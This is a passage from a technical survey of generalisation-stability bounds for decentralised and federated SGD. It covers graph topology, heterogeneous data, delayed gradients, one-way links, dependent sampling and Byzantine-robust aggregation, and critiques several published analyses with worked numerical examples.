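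gap ≤ (2L²/(mn)) Σ αₜ.

This bound is the same as the 2016 convex bound for one machine with mn examples. With m = 10, n = 1,000, L = β = 1 and 10,000 steps of size α = 0.001, the bound is 0.002. For γ-strongly convex losses, the same argument gives a bound of 4L²/(γmn), provided that α is at most P_kk/β on every machine and each machine projects its parameters onto a bounded set.

Step 5 averages over the position of the changed example, so the result is an on-average stability bound. If the changed example is always on machine k, the graph matters a little. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, bound this case by (2L²/n) times the sum of the step sizes, each weighted by the share of its effect that stays on machine k. On the ring of 10, the bound is still about 0.002, because the share settles at one tenth within a few dozen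 steps. For a machine that never communicates, the bound is 0.02. The theorem also allows the graph to change from step to step.

### Why isolated machines get the same bound

The five steps do not require the graph to be connected, so the bound of 0.002 also holds for ten machines that never communicate, although each has trained on only 1,000 examples.

This happens because the gap compares the population risk of machine k's model with its empirical risk on all mn examples. An isolated machine has never seen nine tenths of those examples, so its loss on them is as high as on new data. Only its own tenth can contribute to the gap, so a gap of 0.02 on its own data becomes 0.002 on the whole training set. A badly overfitted model can have a small gap because its loss is also high on most of the training set.

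The cost of a poor graph therefore appears in the training error. For convex losses, Le Bars and colleagues combine their stability bound with a known bound on the optimisation error of the averaged model, which is of order 1/(αT) + αL²/(1 − λ). The excess risk reaches the usual order L/√(mn) if α is about (1 − λ)/(L√(mn)) and T is about √(mn)/(αL). For 10,000 examples in total and L = 1, ignoring constants, that means:

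- 10,000 steps on a complete graph of 10 machines;
- 79,000 steps on a ring of 10;
- 7.6 million steps on a ring of 100.

Richards and Rebeschini reach the same order, up to logarithmic factors, by adapting the step size and the stopping time to the spectral gap. They treat the graph as a setting to tune, since machines can communicate less over a sparse graph if they train for longer. Their simulations for smooth losses qualitatively match the bounds. For non-smooth convex losses their rate is slower, of order (mn)^(−1/3).

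### Where the graph term came from

Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, concluded that decentralisation makes SGD less stable. They analysed the parallel order and the average of all machines' final parameters. Wang and colleagues take the same approach but with a tighter calculation.

1. Average the update over all machines. The columns of P sum to 1, so the mixing cancels and the average w̄ moves by −α times the mean of the m gradients.
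2. Machine k computed its gradient at w_k instead of w̄. Pretending that it used w̄ costs at most αβ‖w_k − w̄‖, in each of the two runs.
3. Gradients push the machines apart and averaging pulls them together. The typical distance from the average before step t is at most 2L Σ_{q<t} α_q λ^(t−1−q).
4. With every gradient taken at w̄, a step is non-expansive when α ≤ 2/β. The changed example adds at most 2αL/m, with probability 1/n.

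Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ 4βL² Σₜ αₜ Σ_{q<t} α_q λ^(t−1−q) + (2L²/(mn)) Σₜ αₜ.

With a constant step size, the first term, or graph term, is at most 4βL²α²T/(1 − λ), which is 0.4 for the ten machines above if λ = 0.9. The second term is 0.002. More data reduces only the second term, so the bound stays near 0.4 however many examples each machine has.

Step 2 is very loose. The two runs use the same examples nearly all the time, so machine k drifts away from the average in nearly the same direction in both. These drifts should largely cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, but the proof adds their lengths. Its bound on the distance between the runs would therefore be above zero even if the two datasets were identical.

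Sun and colleagues get a looser bound because their algorithm projects the parameters onto a ball after every step, so the mixing no longer cancels in step 1. They bound the effect of the mixing by the full distance between the machines' parameters, without the small factor αβ. The table shows all three convex bounds for the running example, and the strongly convex ones for γ = 0.1.

| Analysis | Largest step size (convex) | Convex | Strongly convex |
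|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 2/β | 400 | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2/β | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Le Bars and colleagues | 2/β times the smallest P_kk | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The graph term also undermines the main claim of Wang and colleagues. They prove a high-probability version of the bound that uses the root mean square of the individual examples' influences instead of the largest influence. They then set α = 1/√T and T = mn to derive a gap of order log(1/δ)/√(mn), where δ is here the failure probability. But these choices make α²T = 1, so the graph term alone is 4βL²/(1 − λ), or 40βL² at λ = 0.9, however large n is.

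For smaller step sizes, the rate can be recovered by replacing steps 1 to 4 with the machine-by-machine argument of Le Bars and colleagues, which removes the graph term from the high-probability bound. Their argument works for every fixed sequence of draws. It also bounds the averaged model, because the distance between two averaged models is at most the average of the distances on the individual machines.

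### The order of the steps and the size of the steps

The disagreement comes mainly from slack in the proofs. The order of averaging and gradient steps does not explain it, since Le Bars and colleagues get the same bound for both orders. The choice between one machine's model and the average model does not explain it either, because their bound covers both. They argue that one machine's model is the more natural object to study, as D-SGD never computes the average during training unless the graph is complete.

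But the parallel order does need smaller steps. One example is a ring with an even number of machines and averaging weights of ⅓, where every machine has the loss (β/2)w² and the parameters alternate between +1 and −1 around the ring. Averaging turns a +1 into −⅓, and the gradient step subtracts another αβ. The pattern therefore flips sign at every step and grows whenever α exceeds 2/(3β), which is the limit 2P_kk/β for these weights. In the gradient-first order, the same pattern shrinks for every step size up to 2/β.

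For other graphs, this limit on the step size can be too strict. A complete graph with equal weights has P_kk = 1/m, so the theorem requires α ≤ 2/(mβ), which is 0.02/β for 100 machines. On the same quadratic loss, disagreement between the machines shrinks to zero for any step size below 1/β. The theorem is most restrictive for the graph on which machines reach agreement fastest, and a sharper proof might avoid this.

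### A bound without a Lipschitz constant

Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD*, also found that a sparse graph hurts. They drop the Lipschitz assumption and cover non-convex losses, including some that are not smooth. For smooth losses, their bound on the mean squared parameter distance is of order

1/(mn) + 1/m + λ².

On the ring of 10, the last two terms are 0.1 and 0.76 before constants, and neither shrinks when each machine gets more data.

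To prove the bound, Zhu and colleagues make the unusual assumption that, after training, the difference between the two runs' parameters on each machine is normally distributed. They support this with histograms from 30 ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST with 16 machines, in which the last-layer differences look normal with a mean close to zero. Yet the theorem requires the mean difference to have a squared length of at least 1/m. It therefore assumes that the runs separate by an amount that does not depend on n, so its bound can hardly fall below 1/m.

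Wang and colleagues report that Zeng and Lei obtained sharper bounds in 2025 that require neither Lipschitz nor smooth losses. The graph term still appears in later work, however. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) studies training in which each machine's successive examples depend on one another, and its bounds include an extra term for disagreement between machines.

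### Can a poor graph help?

Le Bars and colleagues suspected that their graph-free bound hides real effects, because it replaces every gradient length with L. Without that replacement, the generalisation gap averaged over machines is at most

(2L/(mn)) Σ αₜ (σ + Gₜ).

Here σ measures how much the gradients vary across a machine's own examples, and Gₜ is the average length of the local gradients, which are the gradients of each machine's own empirical risk. This bound is smallest when every machine quickly fits its own data, which isolated machines do best because averaging pulls each one away from its own minimum.

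Their Theorem 5.3 replaces Gₜ with more explicit quantities, including a graph constant C_W, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes Pˢ − Pˢ⁺¹ over all s. For isolated machines, C_W = 0. If the average initial training loss is 0.5 above its minimum and σ = 0, the bound in the running example is then 0.0006 instead of 0.002.

For every graph with communication, however, C_W is at least 1, because the changes along any eigenvector with eigenvalue strictly between 0 and 1 add up to exactly 1, and negative eigenvalues give more. For the ring of 10, C_W is about 2.6. The term 2L²αT·C_W/(mn) alone is then at least as large as the worst-case bound, so Theorem 5.3 improves on the worst case only if the machines do not communicate, or if one sums the changes only up to step T and training ends before averaging has had much effect.

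### What the experiments measured

Le Bars and colleagues tested the prediction on logistic regression with two-dimensional inputs, randomly flipping 10% of the labels. Twenty machines took 500 steps of size 0.03 on four graphs: complete, ring, no communication, and a complete graph in which each machine had a self-weight of 0.95. With one example per machine, so that σ = 0, the gap depended strongly on the graph and was smallest without communication. With ten examples per machine, the graph mattered less.

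The definition of the gap matters most in the first setting. An isolated machine with a single example has seen 5% of the training set, so its loss on the full training set is almost a test loss and its gap is close to zero. This agrees with the theory, but it is no reason to disconnect the machines because, as Le Bars and colleagues also caution, only a connected graph can reach a low loss on the full training set.

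Sun and colleagues instead trained on two overlapping datasets and recorded the difference in loss between the resulting models. They used ten machines, six graphs and three tasks:

| Task | Loss | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on body-fat measurements | convex | two subsets of 200 from 252 examples |
| Regularised logistic regression on ijcnn1, a standard classification dataset | strongly convex | two subsets of 8,000, differing in 1,000 |
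| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | non-convex | two subsets of 40,000 images |

Smaller steps usually gave smaller differences, and the complete graph gave the smallest. On the ResNet, the difference was erratic. Sun and colleagues read these results as support for their theory, but hundreds or thousands of examples may have changed at once, and the graphs also trained the models at different speeds. In the body-fat task, D-SGD diverged on the ring, which is a failure of optimisation, possibly caused by the stricter step-size limit of the parallel order.

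Zhu and colleagues report that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet generalise better on well-connected graphs. They also cite earlier experiments on a ring, in which the averaged model's validation accuracy fell as the number of machines grew. This decline is compatible with a stability bound that does not depend on the graph, because validation accuracy reflects training error as well as the generalisation gap. According to the table of spectral gaps, going from 10 to 100 machines on a ring slows agreement between them about a hundredfold.

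### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, Le Bars and colleagues combine the spreading argument with the waiting period of Theorem 3.12, the 2016 non-convex bound. The conditions are the same, including non-increasing step sizes of at most c/t, and every machine must also give itself some weight. For either order of steps and any graph, every machine's gap is at most

(1 + 1/(βc)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) / (n · m^(1/(βc+1))).

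Le Bars and colleagues call this weaker than the single-machine bound, which divides by mn, but they compare the two at equal T, and D-SGD processes m examples per step. The two bounds coincide at an equal number of epochs. For example, with L = β = 1 and c = 0.5, one epoch takes 1,000 steps on ten machines with 1,000 examples each and 10,000 steps on one machine with all 10,000 examples. The bound after one epoch is 0.0065 in both cases.

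Sun and colleagues use the same kind of step size but add a graph term that does not shrink with more data. At λ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, this term exceeds 1,000, although the loss is never above 1. Le Bars and colleagues also found an error in the rest of the formula. Machine j draws the changed example with probability 1/n per step, so the waiting period t₀ adds t₀/n to the bound, but Sun and colleagues divide by mn in the final step of their proof.

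The non-convex theorem of Wang and colleagues does not use a waiting period. For a constant step size, its bound is 2L²(2α/(1 − λ) + 1/(βmn))(1 + αβ)^T, which is about 880 in the running example. Neither paper gives a useful guarantee for constant steps on non-convex losses, and single-machine SGD lacks one too.

### Several averaging rounds per step

Machines can also average more than once after each gradient step. *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses Q rounds of averaging per step in the gradient-first order. This amounts to replacing P with P^Q and λ with λ^Q. On the ring of 10, five rounds reduce λ from 0.87 to 0.51, and twenty reduce it to 0.07.

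Their stability argument does not assume bounded gradients. For smooth losses between 0 and 1 and any a > 0, it bounds the gap by three terms:

- t₀/n, for the chance of drawing the changed example early;
- (β + a)/2 times the mean squared parameter distance, given that the runs are still identical at step t₀;
- 1/(2a) times the mean squared gradient on the training examples at the trained model.

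The last term falls as training improves. More averaging rounds reduce the bound on the optimisation error exponentially in Q, which tightens the bound on the generalisation gap through this term. Here a better-connected graph helps generalisation, the opposite of what Le Bars and colleagues describe. The two results do not contradict each other, since both are upper bounds and this one relies on low training error.

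Li and colleagues also conclude that D-SGD cannot match centralised mini-batch SGD even with unlimited rounds. They base this on upper bounds of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/(n·m^(1/(2βc+2))) for D-SGD and T^(βc/(βc+1))/(mn) for the centralised method, but a difference between upper bounds does not show a difference between the methods. With unlimited rounds, every machine ends each step with the exact average of all the gradient updates, which is mini-batch SGD with one example from each machine, so any remaining gap must be tiny. The centralised bound they cite also has the form of the 2016 result for one example per step, whereas the waiting-period argument with batches of m gives the weaker formula of Le Bars and colleagues.

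In their experiment, 50 machines on a ring trained LeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, with different mixes of classes on different machines. Going from one round to five clearly lowered the training loss and raised the test accuracy, but even twenty rounds did worse than mini-batch SGD on both measures. If the ring uses equal weights, up to 90% of the slowest-fading part of the disagreement between machines remains after twenty rounds, so the experiment was far from the limit of infinitely many rounds.

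## Workers with different data, delays or faults

The D-SGD proofs so far assume that every machine draws its data from one distribution, applies each gradient at once, exchanges parameters in both directions and follows the algorithm. The convex proof needs only three conditions. Steps on shared examples must not push the two runs apart, averaging must not increase the total distance between them, and the changed example must be sampled rarely. Different data on different machines violate none of these conditions, but late gradients and robust averaging violate the first, one-way links violate the second, and dependent sampling may violate the third.

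### Different data on each machine

When each machine draws its n examples from its own distribution, the population risk is the average, over machines, of the expected loss on a new example from that machine's distribution. The replacement for a changed example comes from the same machine's distribution, so the swap argument that equates the generalisation gap with on-average stability still works when applied to each machine separately.

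The convex bound (2L²/(mn)) Σ αₜ also holds when machines have different data, and its value does not depend on how much the data differ. The worst case includes datasets in which machines hold conflicting data, and L limits the gradients on all of them. To show the effect of heterogeneity, a proof has to replace L with the gradient lengths that occur in training and average over datasets.

Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, do this for D-SGD in the gradient-first order. They assume that the variance of gradients within one machine is at most σ², and that the mean squared distance between a machine's average gradient and the global average gradient is at most ζ². Suppose half the machines hold examples z near +1, the other half near −1, and the loss is ½(w − z)². At w = 0 the global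 gradient is about zero, but each machine's average gradient has length about 1, so ζ is about 1.

For γ-strongly convex losses, step sizes of order 1/(γt) and about γmn steps, they bound the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

(‖w₀ − w°‖² + σ² + ζ²)/(γmn),

where w₀ is the starting point and w° minimises the empirical risk.

The ζ² term comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the difference between the gradients of the changed example and its replacement by the sum of their lengths. These lengths include the machine's offset from the global average, but both examples belong to the same machine, so their gradients differ only by the variation within it. If σ = 0, all examples on a machine have the same gradient, so replacing one changes nothing and the gap is zero however large ζ is. Ye and colleagues take the gap to be positive in this case.

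They also assume that some model fits the whole distribution perfectly. With strongly convex losses, that model must be the unique minimiser for every example, so all machines have the same best parameters. This rules out the +1 and −1 machines above.

Differences between the workers' data can still widen the generalisation gap indirectly, for instance by keeping gradients large for longer. In one set of experiments, ten machines connected by a random graph trained a regularised linear classifier on MNIST. Splitting the classes more unevenly across machines usually widened the gap, and giving each machine more examples narrowed it.

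### Several local steps between averaging rounds

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to its clients, each client trains on its own data, and the server averages the results. In the basic method, FedAvg, each client takes K SGD steps per round.

The convex argument still holds with local steps, as it did for D-SGD in the gradient-first order. For any K, the bound is therefore still 2L²/(mn) times the sum of all local step sizes.

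Sun, Niu and Wei (2023), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, wanted a bound that depends on heterogeneity. They measure it by d, the total variation distance between a client's distribution and the mixture of all clients' distributions. It is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. If a is the sum of one client's step sizes in a round, the average parameter distance for FedAvg on convex losses is at most

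(2/(mn)) Σ a(1 + βa)(2Ld + E‖∇R(w)‖ + σ),

where the sum runs over rounds and w is the server's model in each. The last bracket limits the length of the changed example's gradient: the population gradient, plus the client's offset from it, plus noise. The factor 1 + βa allows for the client's drift away from the server's model during local training.

For strongly heterogeneous clients, this bound is looser than the ordinary one, which ignores heterogeneity. No gradient has norm above L, but the term 2Ld alone exceeds L once d is above ½. If each client holds two of ten equally common classes, d is 0.8. In that case, with L = β = 1, ten clients with 1,000 examples each and 1,000 rounds of ten steps of size 1/240, the ordinary bound is 0.008 and this one is at least 0.014. This bound is tighter only if clients are similar, noise is low and the population gradient shrinks quickly. The last condition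 is doubtful after the first pass, because the model then settles near the empirical minimiser, where the population gradient is generally not zero.

Sun, Niu and Wei also analyse FedProx and SCAFFOLD. FedProx replaces the local steps with an exact minimisation that keeps each client near the server's model, and its bound has the same form. SCAFFOLD corrects every local step with gradients from the start of the round. The corrected step is no longer a gradient step on one loss, so the bound contains an exponential of the summed step sizes. Their rates for SCAFFOLD require step sizes that shrink as 1/t, even for convex losses.

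Their experiment split MNIST among ten clients at five levels of heterogeneity and compared models at equal training loss. The generalisation gap rose with heterogeneity for all three methods. Equal training loss is a sensible control, but heterogeneous clients probably need more steps to reach it, and some failed to reach the lowest loss level within 1,000 steps. Longer training may therefore explain part of the larger gap.

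*FedSWA* (2025) applies uniform stability to clients with very different data. *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning* (2026) treats smooth non-convex losses and tracks the mean squared distance between two runs' client models through every local step and round.

### Late gradients

Asynchronous training does not wait for slow machines. By the time a gradient reaches the server, other machines have already updated the model τ times, so the update is

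wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α∇f(wₜ₋τ; z).

With delayed gradients, a step on a shared example can push two runs apart even if the loss is convex, because the gradient difference depends on where the runs were τ steps ago. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, the difference e between the runs follows eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − αa·eₜ₋τ. Without delay, e shrinks for any step size α below 2/a. With a delay of 10, it oscillates and grows once α exceeds about 0.15/a.

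Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalizability of Delayed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse this recursion for least-squares problems. With step sizes of at most 1/(20β(τ + 1)), they show that, up to logarithmic factors, the generalisation gap is at most of order (T − τ)/(nτ), or 1/n for strongly convex problems. They conclude that delay makes SGD more stable.

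The factor 1/τ, however, comes from the limit on the step size α. Before that limit is inserted, the leading term is of order α(T − τ)/n, much as for ordinary SGD. At a fixed α and 10,000 steps, a delay of 32 lowers this term by only 0.3%. Ordinary SGD with equally small steps would have the same advantage.

The long-run balance also suggests that delay does not affect stability. If the two gradients on the changed example differ by g, SGD adds αg/n to the average difference e at each step, and the curvature removes αa·e. These cancel at e = g/(an), whatever the delay, provided it is small enough for the recursion to settle. Like their recursion, this calculation concerns the average difference vector, in which opposite differences can cancel. On quadratic losses, delay therefore seems to harm stability only when the step size is too large for it. Using smaller steps to avoid this slows training.

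Their experiments show a stronger effect than this analysis predicts. With the same step size for delays of 4, 8, 16 and 32, longer delays gave smaller generalisation gaps on four standard datasets, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. Deng and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. Slower fitting of the training data would produce the same pattern.

Later results drop the restriction to quadratic losses. In *Stability and Generalization of Asynchronous SGD* (2024), Deng and colleagues bounded on-average parameter stability without a Lipschitz assumption. Their analysis includes losses whose gradients are only Hölder continuous, a class between smooth and non-smooth losses. *Sharper Generalization Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD* (2026) also allows different data on each machine. It finds that asynchrony has a limited effect on excess risk and that asynchronous SGD can in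 some cases match standard SGD.

### One-way links

Some machines can send to a neighbour without receiving anything back. Each sender can still split its parameters into shares that add up to 1, so the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, but the rows may not. When they don't, repeated mixing gives some machines more weight than others.

In a network of three machines, machine 1 sends to 2 and 3, machine 2 sends to 3, and machine 3 sends to 1. At each step, every machine splits its parameters equally between itself and the machines it sends to. In the long run they hold 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of the total instead of a third each. Push-sum corrects this by giving each machine a counter that starts at 1 and is mixed in the same way. The counters approach 1, 2/3 and 4/3, and dividing each machine's parameters by its counter recovers the true average.

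Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs*, describe the graph by its spectral gap 1 − λ and an imbalance parameter δ (not a distance here). On a balanced graph, where every machine has as many incoming as outgoing links, δ = 1/m. On an unbalanced one it is smaller, and push-sum is necessary. The machine-by-machine proof of Le Bars and colleagues relies on rows that sum to 1, so Liang and colleagues compare each machine with the network average instead. For convex losses and a constant step size α, their excess risk is of order

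1/√(mn) + α/(δ(1 − λ)) + α,

up to logarithmic factors. The middle term is the price of the graph, and only smaller steps reduce it.

On a balanced graph, the formula does not reduce to the known result. With δ = 1/m, the middle term is m times larger than the corresponding graph term for ordinary D-SGD, and Le Bars and colleagues had already removed that graph term from the gap. On the ring of 10 with α = 0.001, the middle term is 0.079 before constants, compared with 0.01 for the statistical term at 10,000 examples. Since these are upper bounds, it remains unclear how much of this penalty actually occurs on unbalanced graphs. Liang and colleagues tested push-sum with logistic regression and a small image network on CIFAR-10, and report that the results agree with their theory.

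### Dependent samples

A machine may choose each example based on the previous one, as in a random walk over its stored data. When the walk is near the changed example, the chance of drawing it next is no longer 1/n.

On-average stability removes this difficulty. The argument from *Select without Fear* averages over the changed example instead of over SGD's draws, so it gives a factor of 1/n however each machine chooses its examples. The stability bounds in *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* therefore match those for independent sampling, with no condition on how quickly the chain mixes. The convex rate is 1/√(mn) whether the machines average before or after the gradient step.

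Dependence between successive samples affects the training error. Suppose a machine holds 1,000 examples and, at each step, repeats its current example with probability 0.99 and otherwise picks one at random. In 10,000 steps it sees only about 96 of them. The stability bound is unchanged, but the training error can be high because the model has not trained on most of the data.

The stored examples must still be independent draws from the distribution. The theorem therefore covers a random walk over a fixed dataset, but not reinforcement learning on a stream in which each observation depends on the previous one, although the paper gives reinforcement learning as a motivation.

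### Faulty and malicious machines

A Byzantine machine may send anything, and may adapt to what other machines send. A poisoned machine follows the algorithm but trains on corrupted data. Since one bad message can move an ordinary average arbitrarily far, servers use robust rules to combine gradients. One such rule, SMEA, averages the m − f most tightly clustered of the m gradients, where f is the number of faulty machines it must tolerate.

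Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, compare both kinds of fault, changing one example on an honest machine. Messages from Byzantine machines have no regularity that a proof could use, so the proof inserts the honest machines' average between the two runs. Ordinary stability covers the distance between the honest averages, and the robust rule's error enters once for each run. For convex losses this gives

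ε ≤ 2αL²T(√κ + 1/((m − f)n)),

where κ measures the rule's error and is at least f/(m − 2f). Under poisoning, every gradient still comes from a smooth convex loss, and f/(m − f) replaces √κ for SMEA.

With ten machines, two of them faulty, 1,000 examples per machine, L = 1 and αT = 10, the data term is 0.0025, the Byzantine term is at least 11.5 and the poisoning term is 5. The Byzantine and poisoning terms do not shrink with more data, and both are too large to be informative for losses between 0 and 1.

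This loss of stability can occur in the worst case. For example, if three machines have gradients 0, −1 and just under 1, SMEA averages the first and third because they are the closest pair. A tiny change to one of the first machine's examples can make the first and second the closest pair, which reverses the direction of training. Byzantine machines can do more damage by watching for the change and then altering their messages. Boudou and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for SMEA when at least a third of the machines are Byzantine, but it remains open whether the larger order is unavoidable below a third.

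The generalisation gap can be much smaller than the loss of stability. In their example with one training point per machine, the gap equals uniform stability divided by 4(m − f). With 15 machines, five of them poisoned, and αT = 5, stability is 6 and the gap is 0.15. In simulations, the gap under poisoning closely matched the formula, and their Byzantine attack produced a larger gap for every f from 1 to 7.

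Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* that no robust aggregation rule keeps steps non-expansive for all smooth convex losses with two or more parameters. Only a sum with fixed non-negative weights, plus a constant, has this property.

Taking the median of the gradients in each coordinate can move two runs apart even when every machine's loss is convex. In an example with three machines, the first has the loss ½(w₁ + w₂)², and the other two have constant gradients (10, 5) and (−10, 5). Two runs at (0, 0) and (1, −2) are 2.24 apart. At both points, the median equals the first machine's gradient in coordinate 1 and 5 in coordinate 2, so the aggregate is not the gradient of any convex loss. A step of size 0.5 increases the distance to 2.5, whereas averaging the gradients would reduce it to 2.17.

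When the loss is a sum of one-parameter functions, however, the trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate, keeps the step non-expansive. Least-squares regression has this form only if each input has a single non-zero feature.

For training without a server, Ye and colleagues find an extra term of order (4ρ²m + χ²)(σ² + ζ²) in the bound on the gap, where m is the number of honest machines. Here ρ measures how far the robust rule can stray from a weighted average of honest neighbours, and χ² measures how unequally those weights count the machines. The term does not shrink with more data. They infer that a machine with plenty of data should train alone if all the machines have similar data, and cooperate if data are scarce and the machines' data differ. This is a rule of thumb, because it comes from comparing two upper bounds.

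With two of ten machines attacking, the generalisation gap was much larger than without attacks, and at the most uneven split of the data a machine training alone did even worse. Such a split can leave almost all images of a class on one machine. If that machine is an attacker, the honest machines have almost no images of that class, so the gap measured on a test set with all ten classes would also include the effect of missing data.

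### Results for non-convex losses

Without convexity, the step sizes must again decrease over time. The table lists the leading terms up to constants, where T is the number of rounds in the first row and the number of steps in the others.

| Setting | Step size | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (Sun, Niu and Wei) | at most 1/(24βK(t + 1)) | T^(5/6)/(mn) |
| Delay of up to τ steps (Deng and colleagues, citing earlier work) | c/(t + 3) | T^τ/(nτ) |
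| One-way links (Liang and colleagues) | v/t | T^((1+vβ)/(2+vβ))/(δmn) + T^(vβ/(2+vβ))/(δ(1 − λ)) |

The FedAvg bound shrinks with more data, but over 1,000 rounds a client's local step sizes add up to at most 0.31/β, which allows little training. The bound for delayed updates in *Distributed SGD Generalizes Well Under Asynchrony* (2019) is about 10¹¹ for a delay of 4, 10,000 steps and 10,000 examples. The second term of the bound for one-way links does not depend on n. With vβ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, it is about 500 even on the balanced ring of 10 workers.

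Under the PL condition, Liang and colleagues obtain rates closer to the convex ones, with a factor of 1/(δ(1 − λ)). Li and colleagues' bound for smooth non-convex losses also holds when workers have different data and no server, provided that σ and ζ are finite. For Byzantine machines, Ye and colleagues leave general non-convex losses open unless gradients are bounded, because their bound on the gap contains the training loss, which they can control only for convex problems.
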